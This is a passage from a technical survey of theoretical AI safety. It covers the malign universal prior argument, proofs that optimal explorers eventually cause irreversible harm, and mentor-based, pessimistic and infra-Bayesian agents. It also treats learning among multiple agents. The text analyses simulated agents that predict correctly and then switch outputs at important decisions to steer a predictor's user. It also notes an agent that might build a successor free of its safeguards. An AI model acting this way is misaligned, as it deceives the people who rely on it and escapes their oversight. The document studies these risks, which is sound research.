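2. Intelligent agents evolve in this universe and discover that its physics is simple. They infer that it has a high weight in some universal priors.
3. They work out which channels a short program would be likely to read. They also simulate other universes to find people who use such a prior for important decisions, and they copy those people's data into the channels.
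4. They continue the data correctly until a decision that matters to them, and then write whatever bits will lead the user to decide as they wish.

Xu estimates the first step with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules take about 6 bytes in a compact language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life takes perhaps 8, and the output channel takes 2. To allow for error, Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Xu guesses that data identifying an important decision made with a particular universal prior would contain at least a million bytes.

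These figures do not show that the manipulators' program gets more weight than the best honest program, which simulates our own universe and reads the data off the user's actual sensor. That depends on the total length of each program, and the manipulators' program has to reproduce the same million bytes of data. If the agents copy 2^k different data streams into different channels, their program needs about k more bits to specify which channel to read.

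### Posterior odds for two hypothetical programs

Suppose that the honest program needs 500 bits for the laws and starting state of our universe and 1,500 bits to locate the sensor and decode its readings, for a total of 2,000 bits. The manipulators' program needs 500 bits for its own universe, 100 bits to reach the region where the agents write, and x bits to select our data stream from all those they copy. It also needs bits to account for the probability that the agents try this at all. Christiano, in a discussion with Michael Cohen under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, notes that a probability of 1% adds only 7 bits. The manipulators' total is then 607 + x bits.

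If x is 1,383, the manipulators' program is 10 bits shorter than the honest one, and the odds are 1,024 to 1 in its favor. If x is 1,403, it is 10 bits longer, and the odds are 1,024 to 1 against it. A change of 20 bits, or 1% of the program's length, therefore shifts the odds by a factor of about a million. These lengths are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones to within 1%.

Christiano expects x to be small because the agents select their targets. The honest program has to pick out one sensor from everything in the universe, including dust clouds and the insides of stars. The agents consider only data that someone feeds into a universal prior before an important decision, and only priors that give their own universe a high weight. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together,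 these guesses imply a saving of 30 to 40 bits. Without a saving of 30 bits, odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of the manipulators would become about a million to 1 against them.

As long as both programs predict the same bits, the odds between them do not change, just as with the dogmatic prior. Suppose that at the moment of decision the honest program predicts a 0 and the agents write a 1. If the odds favor the manipulators' program by 1,024 to 1, the predictor gives the 1 a probability of 99.9%. The next bit is in fact a 0, which rules out the manipulators' program, but by then the user has acted.

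Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches. The program contains only the physics of a simulated universe, and the switch follows from what the agents in that universe decide to do.

### Why the error bound allows costly mistakes

Solomonoff's error bound limits the predictor's total loss, here to the honest program's 2,000 bits, but not how that loss is distributed across predictions. A mistake at odds of 1,024 to 1 adds about 10 bits of loss, because the predictor gave the actual bit a probability of only 1/1,025. The bound therefore allows up to 199 such mistakes, and they could all fall on important decisions while a billion routine predictions are correct.

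A defender of the prior had relied on the bound, and a participant in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) pointed out in response that agents with an excellent average record can choose when to make deliberate errors.

Wyeth argues that the influence nevertheless fades. Each important moment that passes without interference rules out the hypotheses that predicted interference then. Fewer than 2^20 moments have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so the remaining hypotheses eventually need longer descriptions and have less weight. But description lengths grow so slowly that the influence could last for many years.

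An agent such as AIXI has less protection than a predictor. The simulated agents could threaten it with zero reward forever if it takes a certain action. This threat would amount to a dogmatic prior that nobody designed. With only the two programs above, at odds of 1,024 to 1, AIXI would avoid the action whenever an alternative was worth more than about 0.001.

### Whether the saving in length is real

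Cohen's main objection is that the simulated agents cannot learn the rule by which the machine turns their universe into output. They can study their physics, but nothing they observe depends on that rule. In Cohen's example, a machine with ten internal states and three binary tapes to read has 80 possible situations. In each it may write a 0, a 1 or nothing, so there are 3^80 possible output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that the agents cannot reduce, however intelligent they are.

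Christiano replies that they can write to many channels at once, such as unusually energetic particle collisions, the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter, or vast numbers of cameras. The honest program also has a problem with channels, because no simple rule reads exactly the bits recorded by one ordinary camera. The total weight of the rules that read this camera must therefore be compared with that of the rules that read something a civilization has built to be read. Christiano is confident that the second total is far larger, but neither he nor Cohen calculates either one.

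Cohen also asks whether a program could select important data directly, without simulating a civilization. Such a program might search for data that someone is using to make a major decision, then continue that data honestly. If it is shorter than the manipulators' program, the manipulators lose their advantage. Christiano expects it to be longer, because it would have to describe the universal prior in the prior's own programming language.

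Wyeth, at first a skeptic, came to accept part of the argument. Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer inside the world is making the predictions, so the honest program needs extra bits to point to one. The manipulators' program needs fewer of these bits because its agents care only about decision makers. But the manipulators' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and provide a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants also have to care about other universes and perhaps coordinate with rival manipulators. Wyeth concludes that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed" but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

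One possible repair is a prior that accounts for the predictor being part of the world, which would give the honest program the same saving. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* discusses this idea and an attack on it, in which other civilizations build predictors of the same kind and feed them our data followed by manipulative bits. The prior would then have to treat those predictors as places where we might be.

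Xu suggests choosing the universal machine at random, perhaps by making it depend on very precise historical data. Manipulators who cannot predict the choice lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain by targeting particular machines. In the example, losing 20 bits is enough to reverse the odds. This fails if the manipulators can simulate our history in detail with little computation, or if many civilizations coordinate to cover all the machines.

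### Computability and limits on running time

A universal prior is uncomputable, so no program can simulate people who use it exactly. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), considers this a serious gap in the argument. The simulated agents could instead study people who use a computable approximation. But a practical approximation would favor fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe until life evolves is extremely slow. The agents would therefore have little weight in the approximation they understand, and they could not understand the universal prior, where they do have weight, well enough to influence it.

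To find out what the user's predictor will do, the agents would also have to simulate it while it simulates their own universe. Each nested simulation runs slower than the one above it, so the agents could never catch up with their own present.

The argument works only if steering a prior takes less computation than calculating it. One reply to nostalgebraist is that such differences are common. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom it will trust without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist responds that in a self-referential system, even a small approximation error can change the outcome completely. The expert example makes partial foresight plausible, but it does not show that the simulated agents could predict well enough to steer the prior.

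A user could also penalize slow programs on purpose. Under a speed prior, each doubling of running time lowers a program's weight as much as one extra bit of length, so a program that runs for 10^60 steps gets a penalty of about 200 bits. This lowers the weight of the manipulators' programs, but an unmanipulated program that simulates our universe from its beginning gets a similar penalty. If both penalties are 200 bits, the odds between the programs do not change. A strict time limit would exclude both.

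The predictor would then have to rely on faster programs that use approximations, as most science does. These programs need not contain a simulated civilization, but one of them could contain a fast reasoner with its own goals. Xu reports Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program may search for a second program and run it without having had time to check that the second is also fast. Time limits therefore exclude the long cosmic history in Christiano's story more reliably than they exclude manipulation.

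### A special case of worries about simulation

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, barely uses program lengths. In the paper's example, humanity asks a superintelligent predictor whether its president will, ten years later, approve of going to war with an alien civilization or of giving in to the aliens' demands. The predictor reasons that simulators could run millions of short simulations of such a moment with few resources, so it is probably in one of them. It then predicts approval for whichever choice the simulators would reward. Program length matters only if the universe is infinite, because one can't simply count simulations there and needs another way to weight them.

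If this is right, replacing the Solomonoff prior would not solve the problem. A reviewer of Xu's essay likewise expects the problem to affect any sufficiently powerful predictor that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its own observations. The argument then applies to more predictors, but it is no more rigorous, since it now depends on guesses about how many simulations exist and why anyone runs them.

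Simulators with opposite goals might cancel out each other's influence. Xu answers that the simplest universe may dominate, because a description 10 bits shorter gives it about a thousand times the weight of a rival. Others object that we could not infer what a simulation's makers want from the fact that we live in one. Matolcsi thinks that, whatever else they want, the makers would all want us to hand power to an AI that works out the likely goals of simulators and serves them.

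### Whether a decision maker should act on it

Matolcsi advises ignoring such simulations in most decisions, even if they are probable. A choice between war and peace affects far more in the real world than in a small simulation that its makers may soon switch off. Suppose the odds of being in a simulation are 1,024 to 1, but the decision matters a million times as much in the real world. The real world then contributes almost a thousand times as much to the expected value. The predictor went wrong because the humans asked it for a probability when they needed an expected value.

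AIXI can't use this remedy because it maximizes the reward it receives, and a reward of 1 counts the same whether it comes from the real world or a simulation. The remedy requires an agent that values what happens in the world outside its reward signal, and the agent's designers would have to specify those values correctly.

People who only worry about the argument have less reason to change their plans. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and Matolcsi expects none of this to matter in practice, at least in the medium term. Xu reports that Christiano applies roughly the same reasoning to the implicit prior of neural networks. But extending it this way needs separate evidence, because training does not weight programs by length alone.

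### What a theorem would have to show

In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Wyeth observed that nobody had made the argument's appeals to algorithmic information theory mathematically rigorous. A theorem would have to fix a universal machine and a true environment, then show that, at some important decision, programs controlled by simulated agents hold most of the posterior weight and make wrong predictions that benefit those agents.

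The proof would need to formally define an agent that controls a program's output, and to bound the length of a program that produces one, including the channel and the choice of target. It would also have to show that computable agents can foresee the user's situation well enough to exploit it, and that the efforts of different agents do not cancel out.

It would also need an upper limit on the combined weight of all honest programs, which means proving that none of them is too short. This may be the hardest part, because by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that any particular string has Kolmogorov complexity above some fixed number of bits. A more realistic goal is a theorem about a restricted class of programs with known lengths and running times, where one could check whether manipulators ever outweigh the honest hypothesis.

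## Exploration that ends in irreversible harm

The argument about irreversible mistakes, unlike the one about malign priors, has a short proof. Two small environments are enough to show that no agent can learn to avoid every such mistake.

In the first environment, action a at step 1 leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and action b leads to a reward of 0 at every step. Later actions change nothing. The second environment swaps the two actions. A policy that starts with a with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)m after m steps in the first environment and pm in the second. These add up to m, so the expected regret is at least m/2 in one of the environments. Setting p = 1/2 gives m/2 in both, and any other p gives more than m/2 in one of them.

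Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a version in which the agent receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action *a*, but taking action *b* once sends it to a state that gives 0 forever. If a second environment swaps the two actions, every algorithm again has linear regret in at least one of the environments, and the prior only affects which one.

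A planner can also run into this problem because it discards information. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) considers planners that use only the average predicted outcome of an action. It constructs two environments with the same averages. In both, a crossing leads to the goal, but in one it may instead end in a state with no exit. The planner acts identically in both environments, so it loses time in at least one. If an episode lasts 100 units of time, the crossing takes 20 and the risk of getting stuck is 10%, the losses in the two environments add up to at least 4 units. The theorem does not cover planners that use the full range of predicted outcomes.

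Every policy is asymptotically optimal in the Heaven or Hell problem, because asymptotic optimality compares policies only from the agent's current situation. Cohen and colleagues write that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally". Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent may likewise become exactly optimal by receiving a reward of 0 forever. Plaut and colleagues object that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

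An agent that meets even this lenient standard in every computable environment has to explore so much that, in many worlds, it eventually does itself irreversible harm.

### Why the agent has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event E, with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. The theorem holds in any true environment μ that satisfies their "No Heaven" assumption, which is that the agent's value eventually stays below 1 by some margin. This assumption rules out near-maximal reward forever, but single rewards of 1 may still occur, even infinitely often.

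An event remains accessible if some situation that a program can detect from the history recurs forever, and some computable k-step plan started in that situation would cause the event with probability at least ε > 0. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible.

When E is the agent's own destruction, the agent therefore either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many options before it could no longer reach any fatal state. The label does not fit every case, since an agent that fenced off the only cliff in its world would also be unable to destroy itself. The theorem holds for every event, good or bad, so the result does not depend on how destruction is defined.

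The proof relies on the "Try Everything" lemma: a strongly optimal agent almost surely repeats every computable plan infinitely often from any recognizable situation that recurs forever. To prove the lemma, fix a situation and a plan of k steps. For each n, let νₙ be the environment that behaves like μ until the agent has completed the plan n times, and then gives reward 1 forever. This environment is computable. A moment is critical for n if the agent has completed the plan n − 1 times and is one step away from completing it again.

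1. Critical moments for n occur only finitely often. Suppose there were infinitely many. The agent must have declined the last step each time, since taking it once would have brought the count to n and ended these moments for good. It therefore gets the same percepts in νₙ as in μ. On such a history, even a randomizing agent's chance of ever taking the last step tends to zero, so its value in νₙ approaches its value in μ, which stays below 1 by some margin. But at each critical moment, taking the last step has value 1 in νₙ. The gap keeps reopening, so the agent is not strongly optimal in νₙ.
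2. A one-step plan gets carried out infinitely often. If the agent stopped after n − 1 completions, every later recurrence of the situation would be a critical moment for n. There would be infinitely many, which contradicts step 1.
3. The same holds for longer plans, by induction. Suppose the lemma holds for the plan's first k − 1 steps, so that the agent completes these infinitely often. If it completed the whole plan only n − 1 times, each later completion of the first k − 1 steps would be a critical moment for n, which again contradicts step 1.

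The theorem follows because, if E remains accessible, the agent infinitely often carries out a plan that causes E with probability at least ε. The chance that E has not happened after N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which tends to zero as N grows. With a risk of 1% per attempt, the agent has about an even chance of avoiding E for 69 attempts and about a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of avoiding it for 500.

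The theorem doesn't determine when the harm happens. If the attempts came at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the 500th would come at about step 10^150. For agents that are only weakly optimal, the result is slightly weaker and concerns situations that recur with a positive long-run frequency. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all try everything in this way, whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds.

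People generally don't aim for this kind of optimality. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. AIXI may likewise stop exploring because the risk seems too great, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

### Letting a mentor explore

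Most regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the environment has no traps or regularly resets. Designers could try to make this assumption true for a while. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents who keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. Plaut and colleagues reply that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations once it leaves the laboratory. The other option is for the agent to ask someone who already knows which actions are safe.

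Delegating once to an advisor is enough to solve the Heaven or Hell problem. In Kosoy's setting, the agent can delegate any action to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least some small probability of choosing a long-term optimal action. The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, but it delegates whenever some remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the intended action. It therefore delegates at the first step, sees the advisor choose *a*, and rules out the environment in which *a* is fatal.

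Kosoy proves a regret bound for any finite set of hypotheses about finite-state Markov decision processes. With geometric discounting, the normalized regret is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Dividing 1 − γ by 10,000, which makes the agent more patient, cuts the regret bound to a tenth and raises the number of delegations about tenfold. The regret bound also grows faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so it gives no guarantee for AIXI's infinite class.

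Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states. Their agent asks for help whenever the current state is too far from any state in which the mentor has already shown it the relevant action. This requires that advice carry over between similar states, meaning that using the mentor's action for one state in another increases the risk by at most a constant times the distance between them. The mentor's policy must also belong to a sufficiently simple class. Under these conditions, the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T.

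The drawback is that the agent may ask for help often. If a state takes n numbers to describe, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n = 1. If n = 10, it is about 530,000, or more than half the steps.

Mentee, which Cohen and colleagues introduced together with their negative result, works in all computable environments. Its usual action is the Bayes-optimal one, and it explores only by letting a mentor act. The probability of deferring depends on how much Mentee expects to learn about the environment and about the mentor's policy, much as Inq's exploration depends on expected information gain. If the effective horizon is bounded and the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers, two things hold with probability 1:

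- The probability of deferring tends to zero.
- In the limit, Mentee's value is at least the value of the mentor's policy from the same history.

As with Inq, the information to gain is finite, so Mentee comes to defer only rarely, and its predictions become accurate for both the mentor's policy and its own. If the mentor's policy remained better by some fixed amount, Mentee would detect this and switch to a policy at least as good.

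Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in 10-by-10 grid worlds. A dispenser at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

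The experiment shows that even a weak mentor can help a great deal, but the agents compared with Mentee had no access to the mentor's knowledge. Mentee also has no general guarantee of safety. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's behavior, but it may still enter a trap while exploiting a mistaken belief.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

An agent can reduce that risk by being pessimistic about anything new. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. With β = 0.95, the models it ignores hold less than 5% of the posterior weight.

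The agent decides whether to defer to the mentor by sampling one model of the world and one of the mentor from its posterior. It defers if the sampled mentor's value in the sampled world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. As with Mentee, the probability of deferring tends to zero, and the agent's value at least matches the mentor's in the limit.

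The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognize within the computational limits of the agent's model class. Let μ_E be the environment that behaves like the true one, μ, until E happens and then gives reward 0 forever. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β)/w(μ_E)

As with a dogmatic prior, the ratio of the weights of μ and μ_E stays fixed until E happens. If the weight of μ_E exceeds 1 − β, the agent must include μ_E among its models, because the other models' combined weight is less than β. Every plan that starts by causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The posterior weight of the true environment can fall by chance, but the probability that it ever drops to 1/c of its initial value is at most 1/c, which gives the bound.

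Unlike a dogmatic agent, the pessimistic agent need not think the punishment likely. It avoids E because it cannot rule the punishment out.

This requires β to be extremely close to 1. Suppose describing the true world takes 1,000 bits and adding the punishment takes another 30. For a 99% guarantee, 1 − β can be at most 0.01 · 2^(−1,030), or about 10^(−312). Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so the agent begins with a much higher weight on the true world. If that weight reaches 1/2, the limit on 1 − β rises to about 5 in a trillion.

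Even a very pessimistic agent does not simply imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer trying to tell whether the choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one will therefore become 99% certain of the bias, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

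This is consistent with the safety theorem, even though the observer's certainty is an unprecedented event, because the theorem only prevents the agent from choosing the action that completes the event. When β is close enough to 1, the mentor almost always makes the toss that produces certainty, after the agent has brought the observer close to it. Likewise, a mentor who is safe when acting alone could complete a harmful sequence that the agent began.

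### The "Golden Handcuffs" agent

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an ordinary Bayesian agent similarly cautious by changing the rewards it considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but environments in the agent's prior can also give −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, a new course of action could raise the agent's reward by at most 1 but lower it by up to L + 1.

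In the "Try Everything" lemma, the agent explores because one more attempt might lead to a much better reward. This motive is weaker with L = 999, because the true rewards all lie in the top thousandth of the range the agent considers possible, which leaves little room for improvement.

The agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy, with two exceptions. If the highest value it expects is −1 or less, a mentor takes the next step. At each step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor also takes over for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps so that the agent can learn from it.

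The safety theorem uses the length K(E) of the shortest program that decides, from the history and the latest action, whether E has just occurred. There is a constant C, the same for every E and L, such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C)

then the agent's optimizing policy never causes E before one of the mentors has done so.

The proof adds up the weight of programs that make the usual predictions until E first occurs and then give a reward of −L forever. A universal prior contains many such programs. Just after E first occurs, they hold at least a share q of the posterior, and q is larger when E is simpler. The agent's expected value is then at most 1 − (L+1)q. If q = 0.001 and L is at least 1,999, this is −1 or less. The optimizing policy acts only when it has an option worth more than −1, so it won't choose an action that causes E.

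The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. Let d(t) be the amount by which the best mentor's value from the current history exceeds the agent's own, or 0 if the agent does at least as well. Only mentors that the agent picks with probability at least ε count. If true rewards are never negative, then

E[d(1)² + … + d(T)²] ≤ T^(2/3) · ln T / (4(1−γ))
+ 12(L+1)² T^(1/3) / (1−γ)²
+ 8L(L+1)² ln(1/w(μ)) / (1−γ)³
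+ 4(L+2)² T^(2/3) ln(1/w(μ)) / ε²
+ 6(L+1)² T^(2/3)

For any fixed L, the right-hand side grows more slowly than T, so the average squared shortfall tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter had proved that their pessimistic agent converges, but only for a single mentor and without a rate of convergence.

The two theorems pull L in opposite directions. To exclude an event that takes 30 bits, with the constant C included, L must be at least 2^30, or about 10⁹. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so their sum is at most T even without a theorem. The capability bound is informative only if it is smaller than T. Its last term alone stays above T until

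T = 216(L+1)⁶ ≈ 3 × 10^56

Each additional bit doubles L and multiplies this time by 64. Excluding only 10-bit events would still require about 2.5 × 10^20 steps.

This does not prove that the agent would perform badly for so long, because a better proof might give a smaller bound. But Ebtekar and Cohen's theorems don't establish that one agent can be both safe from 30-bit events and competent within any realistic time. Ebtekar and Cohen leave the question of whether a practical balance exists to experiments.

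The agent also depends heavily on its mentors early on. With γ = 0.99, the schedule in the theorem leaves a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step 1,000,000 and about 4% of the time around step 10^12. These figures exclude the steps on which a low expected value triggers a handover. The expected number of such steps is at most L · ln(1/w(μ))/(1 − γ), which is about 7 × 10^13 if L = 2^30 and the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe.

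Ebtekar and Cohen also mention that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Worst-case planning without a mentor

Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for Knightian uncertainty, where an agent cannot assign meaningful probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of possible evaluations instead of averaging them, and chooses the policy whose worst-case expected value is highest. The pessimistic agent also plans for the worst case, but only among models with enough posterior weight.

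Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an infra-Bayesian agent on a "trap bandit". One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, unlike a safe one, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The published regrets are consistent with a 1% chance and runs of 100 pulls.

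The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to whether the world was risky, but it used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better. The Bayesian agents assigned prior probabilities to both. Some were greedy, always choosing the arm with the higher expected reward, and others used Thompson sampling.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
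|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

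In a risky world, the expected reward from each pull of the trapped arm is 9.6 lower than from the other arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret there corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm. The greedy agent with the wrong prior typically pulled the trapped arm more than 60 times. The catastrophe rate of 65% is close to the 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had about 100 times the median regret of the greedy Bayesian. Each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.4 to its regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that it chose that arm in 99 of 100 pulls. More time would not help, because it always allows for the trap.

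The Bayesian agents fail because their prior is badly wrong. Once an agent knows which arm is better and gives a risky world probability α, it values that arm at 0.7 − 10α per pull and the other at 0.3. A greedy agent therefore avoids the better arm if α is above 4%. In this bandit, a Bayesian could be as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent by giving the trap a modest probability.

The trap is also milder than those in the theorems, because the agent can keep pulling after a catastrophe and lose nothing further. In the Heaven or Hell problem, a and b have the same worst case, so worst-case planning gives no reason to prefer either, and the agent can do no better than toss a coin. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes how to act where traps may exist as a big open question for both theories.

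### What each repair gives up

Suppose a mentor always pulls a lever that gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever, which nobody has pulled, either gives 0.9 on every pull or, once pulled, makes every later reward 0 whatever the agent does.

Mentee pulls the second lever itself if it assigns a probability above 5/9 to the lever yielding 0.9 per step. At 56%, it accepts a 44% chance of ruin for a possible gain of 0.4 per step. The pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent, if cautious enough, never pull the lever before a mentor does. This protects them if the lever is bad, but if it is good and no mentor ever pulls it, they forgo 0.4 per step forever. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent cannot distinguish good novel outcomes from bad ones. It might never reach an outcome that requires superhuman ability, because no mentor could reach it first.

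Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor on average only if the advisor sometimes chooses the best action. This mentor never pulls the second lever, so the regret guarantee fails if that lever is the better one. The agent of Plaut and colleagues has no regret if it stays at 0.5 forever, because its regret is measured against the mentor, not the best policy. An infra-Bayesian agent that considers both possibilities also stays at 0.5, without a mentor. But someone must include the fatal possibility among its hypotheses, and a safe alternative must exist.

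In bandit problems, *Learning When Not to Learn (2025)* replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. It proves sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs, even though a single action can do irreparable damage. This approach works only where abstaining is safe, which it is not for a surgeon halfway through an operation.

The guarantees also differ in how they define matching a mentor. For Mentee, the pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent, the mentor's value is calculated from the history the agent has produced. If Mentee pulls the second lever and it is the bad one, the mentor could also get only 0 from then on, so Mentee still counts as matching the mentor. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state and makes all the choices. By that measure, Mentee would then fall short of the mentor by 0.5 at every step.

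## Agents whose beliefs exclude each other

Nearly all the positive results so far require the agent's prior to give some weight to the true environment. An ordinary computable world meets this requirement, but a world that contains a second learning agent may not. Each agent then needs a prior that covers the other's behavior, which depends on the other's prior. A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives positive weight to the policies that the other agents follow. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that includes the best responses of agents who are unsure which policy in the class they face.

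### Two players of matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, player 2 gets it if they differ, and the loser gets 0. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium here is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

Suppose they repeat the game, and each believes that the other tosses a coin with a fixed, unknown bias. With a uniform prior over the bias, each predicts whichever side the other has shown more often. Player 1 shows the side it predicts, and player 2 shows the opposite of what it predicts. If both show heads when they are indifferent, player 1 plays 3 heads, 7 tails, 11 heads, 15 tails and so on, while player 2 plays 1 head, 5 tails, 9 heads, 13 tails and so on. Both players' shares of heads tend to 1/2, so the probability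 of heads that each forecasts for the other also tends to 1/2. Yet a forecast that the other player will repeat the last move would be right in nearly every round.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) discusses beliefs of this kind and remarks that it is as though each player were certain of being the more sophisticated one. Both are sure that their opponent tosses a coin, but both are wrong, because an optimizing player shows one side for certain unless the two sides have exactly the same expected reward.

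Some small classes avoid the problem. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. For each step t, the class contains a strategy that cooperates until step t or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. It also contains the strategy that never defects first. Suppose γ = 0.9 and each player gives this last strategy a weight of at least 1/2. Defecting now has a value of at most 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.28, while cooperating until the other player defects has a value of at least 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.18 = 0.39. Both players therefore follow a strategy that the other's prior contains and cooperate, which strengthens their belief that the other will never defect first.

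Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this class no longer always contains a player's best strategy if we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. After both have defected, a player who suspects the other is playing tit for tat may want to cooperate once to restore cooperation, and no strategy in the class does that.

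### Why AIXI is missing from its own class

A natural large class is the set of all computable strategies, meaning those a program can carry out. Suppose player 2 cares only about the next reward in matching pennies and gives positive weight to every deterministic computable strategy for player 1. If a program could compute player 2's moves, another program could run it and always show the same side as player 2. Player 2's prior would then give this copying strategy some positive weight, say 2^(−20).

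Player 2 bets against the side it expects, so it can lose every round only by guessing every move of the copying strategy wrong. But a predictor that gives the true sequence a weight of 2^(−20) makes at most 20 wrong guesses, by the error bound for deterministic sequences. So no program computes player 2's moves, and the best response to the computable strategies is not itself computable.

AIXI's class also contains environments that are only lower semicomputable, but it still does not contain matching pennies against an opponent that plays as AIXI would in the role of player 2. Suppose it did. A program could then use the percepts to compute AIXI's move after every history of the game, and always match it. Let ν be the environment in which AIXI, as player 2, faces this program.

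AIXI gets a reward of 0 in every round of ν, so by on-policy convergence its estimate of its own value tends to 0. But, as in Orseau's proof, the posterior weight of ν never falls below w(ν). The policy of always showing the side that AIXI would not show has value 1 in ν. AIXI would therefore always have a plan that it values at w(ν) or more, which contradicts its estimate tending to 0.

The class therefore doesn't contain the game against AIXI. When two copies of AIXI play matching pennies, each has a prior that excludes its actual environment, so neither has any of the guarantees that require the prior to contain the true environment. According to Leike and colleagues, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, but two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

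### What a grain of truth would guarantee

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players with suitable beliefs eventually play almost as they would in an equilibrium. The players repeat a known game forever. Each knows its own rewards but need not know the others', sees all past moves, holds independent beliefs about the other players' strategies, and maximizes its expected discounted reward.

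The theorem requires each player's beliefs to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the strategies actually played. A grain of truth is enough to ensure this. If this requirement is met, then for every ε > 0, with probability 1, there is a time after which play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

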